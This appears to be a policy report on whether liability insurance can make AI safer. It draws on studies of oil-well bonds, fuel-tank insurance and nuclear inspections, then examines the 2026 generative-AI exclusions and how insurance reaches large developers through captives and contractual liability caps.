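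The best reason to expect a different result with AI is that insurers can test the products directly. Trout notes that attacking a live AI system to find its faults is fairly cheap. It is also more efficient than inspecting company networks, which all differ, because a vendor may sell much the same agent to hundreds of customers. One good test can then inform hundreds of policies, although each customer's data and permissions create additional risks.

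Cyber insurers could have tested their customers more thoroughly, but many used questionnaires to avoid losing business. AI insurers will be tempted to do the same unless buyers insist on tests. AI insurers also know less than cyber insurers about what to require. Security experts have for decades recommended installing software updates promptly, while AI developers agree on little beyond general ideas such as audits and testing.

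Secrecy could be worse with AI. In a ransomware attack, lost business often costs more than lawsuits, so a company has strong reasons to learn what went wrong. When a chatbot injures a user, the developer's main cost may be the lawsuit itself, and a frank internal report could be the best evidence against it. An insurer that wants to learn from such cases would have to require those reports before any claim arises, and find a way to read them without making them available to plaintiffs.

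## Measured effects of insurance on safety in other industries

Companies choose whether to buy cyber insurance, so researchers struggle to separate its effect from other differences between buyers and non-buyers. They can learn more when a law changes the insurance rules for one group of companies but not for a similar group. The two strongest studies of this kind, on oil wells and underground fuel tanks, both found less harm after the change.

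### Bonds for Texas oil and gas wells

When an oil well stops producing, its owner should plug it with cement to keep pollution out of the groundwater. Plugging costs money and earns nothing. Many Texas producers were judgment-proof in the sense of Shavell's model, with too little money to fear a fine. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, counted 5,302 producers in the state in 2001, a fifth of them with yearly revenues of about $33,000 or less. Over 2001 and 2002 Texas imposed $5.2 million in penalties and collected $1.7 million. When it failed to collect, the reason was most often that the firm had gone out of business and had no assets.

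Since 1991 Texas had required some producers to hold a surety bond, an insurer's promise to pay the state, up to a fixed amount, for environmental damage left by a bankrupt producer. Most firms instead paid a $100 yearly fee, an option the state offered to those with clean records. A 2001 law abolished that option, and each firm had to comply when it next renewed its operating licence.

A producer with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond. Insurers typically charged 1–2.5% of the bond's value a year, but firms with weak finances or poor safety records could pay 15% or more. The same bond could therefore cost one firm $250 a year and another $3,750, which would be more than a tenth of the revenue of a firm that took in $33,000.

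Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the requirement substantially improved environmental outcomes among small firms. The details are in Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*:

- Among the smallest fifth of established firms, 28% left the industry in the year the rule took effect, compared with about 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure was 7% in both years.
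- Before the rule, departing firms abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month. Afterwards they abandoned about three.
- Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%.
- Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, fell by 69% relative to the amount of drilling, or by 51% after allowing for the trend in neighbouring Louisiana.

The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations fell among small producers but not large ones. This supports Boomhower's explanation, because large producers could already pay for the damage they caused. Boomhower also checked the other rules that Texas changed for the industry in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural.

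The result for blowouts is harder to believe. In Boomhower's earlier data, the smaller firms that together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas accounted for nearly all abandoned wells but only 40% of blowouts. Even if those firms had stopped having blowouts, the total would have fallen by only 40%, so something besides the bond probably contributed to the drop.

Some of the improvement came from insurers deciding which firms could stay in business. Firms with the worst records left the industry, and most of their production moved to larger firms with better records. Insurers can therefore reduce harm without making individual firms more careful, as long as the law stops companies from operating without insurance.

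Unlike a liability insurer, an insurer that issues a surety bond can demand its money back from the producer if it has to pay the state. The producer therefore has more reason to take care than a company whose liability insurer pays the claim, so the Texas results may overstate what ordinary liability insurance would achieve.

The bonds were also small compared with the cost of plugging a well. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), puts the typical cost at $20,000 to $180,000 per well. A $25,000 bond for ten wells provides $2,500 for each. Owners may also avoid the cost by selling their wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-value American wells are especially likely to pass to low-value firms, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after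 a transfer.

### Private insurance for underground fuel tanks

In 1988 new US federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to show that they could pay for a leak. They could buy at least $1 million of private insurance or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created funds that charged every owner the same small fee, whether the tank was new fibreglass or old bare steel. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to save its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims and required owners to buy private insurance from July 1995.

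Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared what happened next in the three states:

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

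Private premiums gave owners a financial reason to replace bad tanks. In 2004 Zurich, a large insurer, charged a base premium of $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. The premium savings from choosing a double-walled tank were worth more than $5,300 over 30 years, while the tank cost about $3,000 extra. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, which Yin and colleagues estimated would cost the owner about $2,700. Under a state fund, the owner would bear that cost and save nothing on premiums.

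About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout the period, and the rest came from stations that eventually closed. Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but the stations it lost had leaked more often.

Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. They assume that without the switch, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 facilities as the rate in Illinois. But Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate would instead have fallen by the same percentage as in Illinois, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a reduction of about a quarter.

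Michigan was the only state in the comparison that changed its policy, so something else that happened there could explain part of the difference. Owners with private insurance also had more reason to hide leaks, because reporting one raised their premiums by 10–20%. Yin and colleagues think few did. The fine for not reporting was $11,000 a day, inspectors tested the site whenever an owner removed a tank, and buyers normally tested the soil before buying a station.

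Regulators were responsible for much of the overall decline. Federal standards required better tanks and leak detectors in all three states, which helps to explain why leaks fell so much in Illinois and Indiana. Michigan and Illinois each inspected 30–40% of facilities a year, so more frequent state inspections do not explain Michigan's extra improvement. But private insurers depended on regulators, because without compulsory leak detection and reporting, insurers would have known much less about which tanks leaked.

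Insurers could also be stricter than the officials who ran the state funds. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that states did not always use their power to withhold money from owners who broke the rules. Owners and legislators saw the payments as an entitlement, and officials cared more about cleaning up the pollution than about punishment. In 1997, one private insurer refused to cover a typical system with bare steel tanks from 1975. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues more generally that insurance can work where fines and safety rules fail, because small firms can escape fines through bankruptcy and may ignore the rules.

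The Michigan study compares owners whose premiums depend on their precautions with owners whose premiums do not. Owners in all three states were insured, so the study does not show that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones. Texas provides better evidence on whether insurance itself helps, because most producers had no bond before the law changed.

### Car drivers with and without monitoring

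Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied an American car insurer that offered discounts to customers who agreed to use a device that monitored their driving. Their data covered more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016, according to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*. Drivers who volunteered were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer still while the insurer monitored them.

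This result supports the theory that insurance makes people more careful when the insurer can see what they do. But drivers who volunteer for monitoring may respond to it more than other drivers would, and the 30% figure applies only to the period of monitoring. Many drivers did not want the device, so the insurer had to offer large discounts. Jin and Vasserman received funding from the Geneva Association, the insurers' association that surveyed demand for AI cover.

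More insurance can lead to more deaths when insurers can observe less of what policyholders do. In a 2004 article, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. They found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured, which Trout calls strong evidence of moral hazard. The main weakness of such a comparison is that states that changed their insurance laws may also have differed in other ways that affected road safety.

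Under no-fault laws, each driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the crash. Trout reports that the many comparisons of states with and without these laws have found no conclusive evidence that they lead to more accidents. In theory they should, because they reduce what careless drivers owe to others.

Cohen and Dehejia studied what happens when more drivers have insurance, while Jin and Vasserman studied what happens when an insurer learns more about drivers who already have it, so the two results are compatible. A law that requires AI companies to buy insurance could therefore make them less careful if their insurers don't also find out how they behave.

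### Pollution, police and company directors

Trout argues that insurance works best against catastrophes, and he cites studies of pollution. For small, frequent pollution, he cites a 2022 study by Shiyi Chen and colleagues, who found signs of moral hazard when Chinese firms bought environmental liability insurance. But a 2023 study of Chinese pollution insurance by Beibei Shi and colleagues suggests, at best, a weak improvement. Trout contrasts these results with studies of oil spills and leaking tanks, where insurance seems to have reduced harm.

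Fuel tank leaks are a poor example of a catastrophe, though. Before 1995, Michigan had six or seven leaks a year for every 100 facilities, and an average leak costs about $125,000 to clean up. That could ruin the owner of a small station, but insurers saw enough leaks to learn which tanks were dangerous. They may have succeeded more because they could easily check a tank's age and material than because of the size of the losses. If so, their success is weak evidence that insurers could prevent rare AI disasters.

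In policing, there is more evidence of what insurers do than of how well it works. John Rappaport's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016) describes how insurers of American police departments, including pools owned by the local governments they insure, review departments' policies, support training and threaten to withdraw cover. A small town may take that threat seriously, because without cover it would have to pay a large court judgment from its own budget. But Rappaport relied largely on interviews, which cannot show how much the insurers reduced police misconduct.

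Insurers of company directors seem to do much less. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in that market for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006). Trout cites their work as showing that these insurers often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit misconduct. Like Rappaport's study, theirs did not compare insured companies with uninsured ones, so it cannot show whether the insurance made misconduct more common.

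Trout also describes research by Talesh on insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims. These insurers mostly coached employers to avoid lawsuits and did less to help them create healthier workplaces.

### Boilers and nuclear reactors

Some insurers send engineers to inspect what they insure. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspections and insurance together at a time when steam boilers often exploded. Its inspectors looked for corrosion and cracks, checked the safety valve and pressure gauge, and set a safe pressure limit for the boiler. An owner who ignored their advice could lose coverage.

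Boilers suit this approach because they usually wear out in ways an expert can see. An inspector who has examined hundreds of similar boilers may also notice a problem the owner has never seen.

Boiler explosions became much rarer, but it is hard to say how much insurers contributed. Steel and boiler designs improved over the same decades, engineers published a common safety code in 1915, and many states made inspections compulsory. States often let insurers' licensed inspectors carry out these inspections, so one visit can meet both the insurer's and the state's requirements.

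American Nuclear Insurers covers power plants' liability to the public and insures only the nuclear industry. According to Trout, its permanent staff includes nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants and use what they find to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor for each one. The insurer uses this factor to adjust the plant's premium.

The effect on the premium may matter less than the inspection itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that the factor reduces a well-run plant's annual premium to $800,000 and raises a badly run plant's to $1.2 million, a difference of $400,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its electricity for $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so the operator would lose more from a one-day shutdown than it could save on its premium in a year. An inspection can reveal a fault before it causes a shutdown, and a plant needs this insurance to operate.

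The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each plant about every two years. They watch staff work, examine maintenance and training, and give the plant an overall grade. INPO does not publish the grades, but the operators' chief executives learn how their plants compare, so a bad grade is embarrassing.

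Nuclear operators have good reason to care about one another's INPO grades, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures their plants against damage and long shutdowns. The mutual has used INPO's grades in setting premiums, so a bad grade can raise an operator's premiums as well as embarrass it.

None of this shows how much safer insurers have made nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down. Every American plant has had the regulator, INPO and the insurers at the same time, so researchers have no plants without insurers' inspections to compare them with. Trout reasonably cites the engineers and inspections as evidence that a specialised insurer works hard to prevent losses, but they don't show that this work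 has reduced accidents.

### Which conditions AI companies meet

The table compares these cases with AI on five conditions that might help insurers improve safety. The row for AI developers covers only the few companies that build the most powerful models.

| Case | Few, large customers | Specialised or mutual insurer | Precautions easy to observe | Compulsory cover | Stable technology | Effect on harm |
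|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas oil and gas | No | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes | Less harm |
| Michigan fuel tanks | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less harm |
| Monitored drivers | No | No | Yes | Yes, but not the monitoring | Yes | Less harm |
| Boilers | No | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Fairly | Not isolated |
| Nuclear plants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not isolated |
| AI deployers | No | A few | Partly | No | No | Unknown |
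| AI developers | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Unknown |

Trout puts most weight on the type of insurer and the size of the customer. He notes that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, and that even sceptics accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. He also cites research, including a study of housing insurance in Switzerland, in which monopoly insurers, which could not lose customers to rivals, invested more in preventing losses.

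But the studies that measured a fall in harm involved thousands of small businesses or drivers, and the fuel tank insurers were competing commercial companies. Those insurers could ask when the owner had installed the tank and what it was made of, then look up the premium, so they did not need to send engineers to every station. Compulsory cover also mattered, because without it the owners of the worst tanks could have gone uninsured.

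Tank insurance is the more relevant model for AI deployers because there are so many of them. An insurer could set their premiums from a short list of facts, such as whether an agent can move money and whether a person approves large payments. But insurers do not yet know which facts about an AI agent best predict losses, whereas they know that old steel tanks leak. A deployer can also change its agent's model in an afternoon, while an owner may keep the same tank for 30 years. Deployers who dislike an insurer's questions can usually go without AI cover, unless their customers insist on it.

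Insurers also need to learn about harm fairly soon after it happens. Trout gives asbestos as a cautionary example. Workers breathed in the fibres in the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, when higher premiums could no longer change what their employers had done. Deployers will notice an unauthorised refund quickly, but it may take years to find out whether a chatbot has harmed its users' mental health.

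AI developers look more like nuclear operators. There are few of them, and their premiums could be large enough to pay for an insurer's own experts. But no specialised insurer inspects all of them, they have no mutual insurer, and no law makes them buy cover. They may also replace their best models within months, while a nuclear inspector can return to the same reactor for decades.

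## Exclusions and their effect on companies that use AI

Many companies have had some cover for AI losses under ordinary business policies that do not mention AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding those losses. An insurer that adds such an exclusion doesn't need to estimate the risk or inspect anything. The company then has to pay for its own AI losses, and the insurer has no further reason to ask how the company uses AI.

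### How an insurer adds an exclusion

An insurer can write its own exclusion or take one from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. Most insurers build their general liability policies on ISO's standard forms, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). Insurers had asked for a way to deal with generative AI, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big I, the American association of independent insurance agents. ISO proposed the new generative AI exclusions in many states at once, in the same batch as exclusions for assault and human trafficking (PropertyCasualty360, 2025).

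The insurer files the form with the insurance commissioner of each state where it plans to use the form. States differ in whether the insurer has to wait for approval. CSIS notes that commissioners monitor solvency and consumer protection but do not generally tell insurers which risks to cover, so approval does not mean that a state considers AI too dangerous to insure. The insurer then attaches the form to a customer's policy, usually at the yearly renewal. ISO's forms are optional, so an insurer can have permission to use them in every state without adding them to any policy.

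Three versions have been available since January 2026:

- **CG 40 47** removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. This last category includes defamation and some disputes over advertisements.
- **CG 40 48** removes only personal and advertising injury. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* gives the example of a small marketing firm whose AI-written advertisement resembles a competitor's slogan.
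- **CG 35 08** removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate kind of cover, for products and finished work. Contractors rely on it after a job ends.

All three define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". This definition includes chatbots, and probably agents, because an agent's model writes text or code to operate other software.

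The forms affect only general liability insurance. If a chatbot developer's policy included CG 40 47, the policy would be very unlikely to pay for an injury like the Florida pastor's. But the form would make no difference to a law firm whose client lost money because of an invented citation, since the firm would claim under its professional liability policy. According to Insurance Insider, AI losses fall under so many kinds of policy that writing one exclusion for all of them is nearly impossible.

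W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a broader exclusion than ISO did. It applies to directors' and officers' insurance, errors and omissions insurance, and fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage employee benefits. It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Suppose criminals use AI to fake a video of an executive and steal money from a company, and its shareholders sue the directors for failing to prevent the theft. Berkley could refuse to pay even if the company had never used AI, because the criminals did. The word "alleged" might also let Berkley refuse a claim before anyone has proved that AI was involved.

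Some definitions of AI are also much broader than ISO's. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes one that includes systems producing predictions, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, it could apply to software that companies have used for years.

### How widely insurers use the exclusions

Most of the available figures are counts of filings. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report in which The Information said that states had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

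*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a more detailed count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 (58%) were in force. This share is compatible with the approval rate of over 80%, because the two figures cover different filings and dates, and a state may approve a form months before it takes effect.

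A record can be in force without affecting any policy. An insurance group with three subsidiaries that each file two forms in 49 states could produce 294 records before changing any customer's cover. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites the same 2,369 records, but they do not support the headline's claim about policies. The number of affected policies could be far higher or far lower. The article also names Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among the insurers that had filed by April. These companies have so many customers that their decisions at renewal matter more than the number of records.

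There is little evidence about those decisions. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, predicted before the forms took effect that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells cover for the losses the forms exclude. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes CG 40 47 as "beginning to appear" on policies.

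Reports from later in the year suggest wider use. Recamara (2026), in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, describes how brokers urged businesses in October to check their cover. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies. But nobody seems to have published the share of policies that contain an AI exclusion. Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication. Most of the filings are American, and Insurance Insider found much less of this activity in the United Kingdom.

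### Disputes over silent cover

Silent AI cover matters because customers are already suffering losses from AI. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a 2026 Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals reported such losses among customers. Whether a silent policy pays depends on how a court applies its ordinary wording to the facts.

Suppose a contractor asks a chatbot how many brackets a balcony needs. The chatbot gives too low a number, a worker also fits the brackets badly, and the balcony falls on someone. The contractor's general liability policy doesn't mention AI. The insurer will probably pay, because the case looks much like any other building accident.

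SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists questions that courts will have to answer in harder cases, including whether harm caused by AI is an "occurrence", the event that triggers a general liability policy, and whether a suicide breaks the chain of causation between a chatbot and a death. Courts also have to decide whether an AI system is a product, a professional service or information, because different policies cover each. Leung and colleagues consider this harder than the earlier problem of silent cyber cover. Those disputes were usually about whether a cyberattack had caused an ordinary kind of loss. With AI, the parties may disagree about whether the AI caused the loss, was a tool someone used to cause it, or had little to do with it.

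Under CG 40 47, the insurer in the balcony dispute would argue that the injury arose out of generative AI because the chatbot's answer contributed to it. Matt Levin, head of research at Trades Coverage, says that the exclusion could apply even if the contractor used AI for only a small part of the job. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, an alert from the law firm Shumaker, also warns that AI need not be the only cause. The contractor would reply that the worker's mistake caused the accident, and that courts should resolve any ambiguity in the customer's favour.

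Courts have not yet decided a leading case on insurance coverage for AI. Until there is one, an AI exclusion avoids some of the disputes over coverage that arise when a policy doesn't mention AI, but it creates others about whether AI was involved. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects the first big disputes to be over errors and omissions policies and directors' and officers' policies.

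AI exclusions could discourage companies from keeping good records. A contractor that saves a chatbot's answer and an engineer's check of it can show an injured person's lawyer that it took care, but the same file shows the insurer that the contractor used AI. After cyberattacks, lawyers often avoided written reports because claimants might use them. With an AI exclusion, a company also has to worry that its own insurer will use the records to deny coverage.

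### What an exclusion does to incentives

Shavell's model helps to show which companies an exclusion might make more careful. Suppose a company's AI agent has a 5% chance each year of causing $2 million of harm to someone else. Testing and human review would cost $30,000 a year and cut that chance to 2%. A policy with silent cover pays for everything above a $100,000 retention, and its premium does not depend on how the company uses AI. The table shows how much the company would save each year by taking care. (All these figures are invented.)

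| Company's assets | Silent cover | Exclusion | Affirmative cover, premium depends on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $3,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| $200,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |

With silent cover, neither company has a financial reason to spend $30,000 on care, because an accident costs it only the retention. This is moral hazard, and the exclusion removes it. The larger company now has to pay the whole $2 million itself, so care saves it $60,000. For this company, the exclusion works as well as accurately priced insurance, and the insurer needs no data.

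The smaller company can lose only its $200,000, so the exclusion raises the amount it saves by taking care to just $6,000. The company still won't pay for testing and review. If an accident happens, the victim can collect at most $200,000. Under the silent policy, the victim would have received the full $2 million.

Accurately priced affirmative cover would make the smaller company careful. But the company, like the judgment-proof firm in Shavell's model, would probably buy that cover only if a customer or a law required it.

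Exclusions also affect how much companies use AI. With silent cover, the agent costs the larger company only $5,000 a year in expected losses. It costs society at least $70,000, even with proper care. If the agent earns the company $40,000 a year, the company will use it under silent cover and stop after an exclusion. Society is better off when it stops. Slower adoption of AI, which CSIS treats as a drawback of exclusions, would be a benefit in cases like this one, because the insurer's other customers had been subsidising the agent through their premiums.

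Real exclusions are cruder than the one in this example. If the balcony falls, the CG 40 47 exclusion applies whether or not the contractor had an engineer check the chatbot's answer. The check makes an accident less likely, but the contractor keeps its full cover only if it avoids AI. Because it could also lose cover for an accident that was mostly a worker's fault, it might avoid AI even where AI would make the job safer.

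### What companies have done so far

Companies may not notice an exclusion. Those that do can use less AI, demand better terms from vendors, negotiate with the insurer or buy separate cover. Most of the evidence comes from lawyers and brokers, who earn money by helping companies with such problems.

There is little sign that companies are using less AI. CSIS predicts that they will use less if insurers attach exclusions widely, but does not measure the effect. Rosanes cites a ServiceTitan survey of more than 1,000 people in the contracting business, in which 38% said that AI had a measurable impact on their business, up from 17% in 2025. Insurers were filing exclusions for contractors' policies during the same period. But the survey does not rule out an effect, because few contractors may have had an exclusion in their policies yet.

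Deployers have good reason to ask their vendors for more protection, since vendors usually cap what they owe. Honigman, a law firm, warns that a vendor that promises to pay may have no insurance to cover the payment. It adds that a deployer probably can't use technology errors and omissions insurance, which is designed for companies that provide technology to others. A deployer could require its vendor to hold a policy without an AI exclusion, but there is no good evidence on how many deployers do this.

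In construction, companies that use AI may face pressure from their customers. Gallagher warns that a gap in cover can affect whether a contractor complies with its contracts or qualifies to bid for work. If a building's owner insists on general liability cover without an AI exclusion, the contractor will have to find another insurer, change how it works or lose the job. This pressure depends on owners reading the contractor's policy closely enough to find the exclusion.

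Some companies can get the exclusion removed. Haynes Boone, a law firm that represents policyholders, says that success depends partly on how important the customer is to the insurer. Large companies will therefore find it easier than small ones to keep their cover. This is bad for victims, because small companies are less likely to be able to pay them without insurance. Competition may also help smaller customers. McMullin notes that broad exclusions make a policy less attractive, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

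Companies can also buy affirmative cover. Testudo, for example, designed a policy for businesses that use other companies' generative AI. According to Big I, the policy covers injuries, property damage, defamation and financial losses caused by AI output, and does not involve "invasive, time-consuming audits". The lack of audits makes the policy easier to sell, but it also means that a company could replace its silent cover with Testudo's policy without anybody testing its AI.

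The best-supported finding is that companies don't notice the exclusions. Lucas reports that most brokers' clients have not checked their cover. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that cover may be disappearing quietly, as insurers separately narrow their cyber, technology, directors' and employment policies until no single policy covers everything. Similarly, in the Geneva Association's survey, most of the larger firms thought they already had cover.

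An exclusion that nobody notices combines the worst effects of both arrangements. The larger company in the example thinks it has only $100,000 at stake, so it does not pay for testing or review, but it must pay the full $2 million if something goes wrong. The smaller company also takes no more care than before, and its victim goes mostly uncompensated.

Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) advises companies to search their renewal documents for terms such as "generative models", find out which departments use AI, decide when a person must review its output, and ask brokers for affirmative cover. This is only advice so far, but if many companies followed it, exclusions would improve how they manage AI even without inspections by insurers.

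### Withdrawal or the start of a market

CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in the United States, and that they are "regulating by withdrawal". In earlier industries, it says, insurers first excluded risks and eventually covered customers who met certain conditions. With AI, they have introduced exclusions but have barely begun to offer conditional cover.

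This description is too strong for 2026. As CSIS acknowledges, a filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and so far insurers have mostly obtained that option rather than used it. Lam also reasonably argues that underwriters who could not exclude a risk they don't understand might "walk away" from the customer altogether. A contractor that loses cover for AI but keeps it for every other kind of accident is much better off than one with no policy.

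Sharkey and Abraham, by contrast, predict in their 2026 essay that concerns about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because policies that don't mention AI already cover AI liability and explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They also want courts to treat different kinds of AI liability separately, so that trouble insuring one kind does not affect the others.

They had a draft by November 2025, before ISO's forms took effect and before most of the filings. Exclusions weaken the first part of their argument by removing the silent cover it relies on, but could make the second part more likely to come true. Lyons recalls that about twenty years ago, insurers found that ordinary policies were covering hacking and data breaches they had never priced. They added exclusions, and companies began to buy separate cyber policies.

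The comparison has weaknesses. Rosanes points out that companies could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability, whereas no admitted (state-licensed) insurer yet sells a replacement for the AI cover that contractors are losing. Specialists such as Testudo sell through Lloyd's of London instead. Estimates of the American cyber insurance market also differ. The broker Assured reported $7.1 billion in premiums, while Sharkey and Abraham put the market at $16.6 billion. The market is large by either figure, but CSIS estimates that it took about twenty years to mature.

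Leung and colleagues found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type, covering some, such as a model missing a performance target, and excluding others. The evidence therefore doesn't fit a general withdrawal or a general expansion. Such a market could grow quickly and still not cover injuries caused by a small company's chatbot.

Sharkey and Abraham could also be right about the market even if deployers don't become more careful, as the growth of cyber insurance suggests. If a company replaces its silent cover with a policy that charges for AI but involves no tests, it will pay more and the people it harms will have someone to collect from, but the company may be no more careful.

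## Whether insurance can influence the largest AI developers

An insurer that asks one of the largest AI developers for more testing has little to bargain with. The developer's policies are small compared with what it might owe, so it already pays for most of its AI losses itself, as a contractor must when its insurer excludes AI.

### How much cover developers have

In October 2025, press reports put OpenAI's insurance cover at up to $300 million, and CSIS still used roughly that figure in 2026. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times as large. According to CSIS, Anthropic agreed to pay it from its own balance sheet, but Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for it, so insurers may have paid part of it.

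Sellers was describing Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document American companies file before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

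Warnings like these inform investors and also protect the company, since shareholders who knew about a risk can't easily claim later that executives hid it. The warnings may save directors' and officers' insurers money without making any model safer. Those insurers have some leverage over a developer because its leaders want protection from shareholders' lawsuits, and Sellers reports that Anthropic's costs for this cover are rising. But Baker and Griffith found in interviews that such insurers rarely tried to change how a company behaved.

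Insurers have even less influence through the standard policies that large customers demand, since they can sell those without examining a model.

### Captives and self-insurance

A company that cannot buy enough cover can self-insure, which means paying for losses out of its own money. CSIS says Anthropic is reportedly considering using investors' funds for future settlements.

Investors who expect to pay for accidents might press for more safety, but they may not have enough votes to require it. After Anthropic's share sale, a company controlled by Anthropic's co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. A separate trust can generally elect a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic.

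A captive is a more formal kind of self-insurance. The developer sets up its own insurance company, gives it capital and pays it premiums, and the captive pays the developer's claims. This has three advantages: it sets money aside before an accident, it can cover risks that other insurers refuse, and setting a premium requires someone to estimate those risks.

But a captive puts no outside pressure on its owner to be safer. Suppose it charges its owner $50 million a year and offers a 20% discount for an extra month of safety testing. The developer saves $10 million, but the captive loses the same amount, so the group is no better off. If the captive refuses cover, the same shareholders still pay for an accident. The regulators who license captives mainly check that they can pay claims, and do not judge whether the owner's models are safe.

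An outsider can still become involved if the captive buys reinsurance. A reinsurer that agrees to pay losses above $100 million, for example, has its own money at stake and can ask to see test results. Trout would not let developers meet an insurance requirement with a captive that insures only its owner.

Captives are already common in mining and oil, and they are now growing quickly among AI data centres, according to *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026). Those captives cover physical risks to the buildings and equipment, not harm that a model causes to other people. Still, their growth shows that companies in this industry are willing to insure themselves when outside cover is scarce or expensive.

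### Where contracts send the risk

Developers' standard contracts with business customers commonly limit the developer's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. This can greatly reduce the developer's share of a loss.

A startup pays a developer $500,000 a year to use its model. The startup builds an agent that books follow-up appointments, and charges a hospital $100,000 a year for it. The agent drops an urgent appointment, and a patient suffers $5 million of harm.

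1. The patient sues the hospital and wins $5 million.
2. The hospital claims against the startup, whose contract limits the payment to $100,000.
3. The startup passes its $100,000 loss on to the developer, whose own cap is high enough to cover it.

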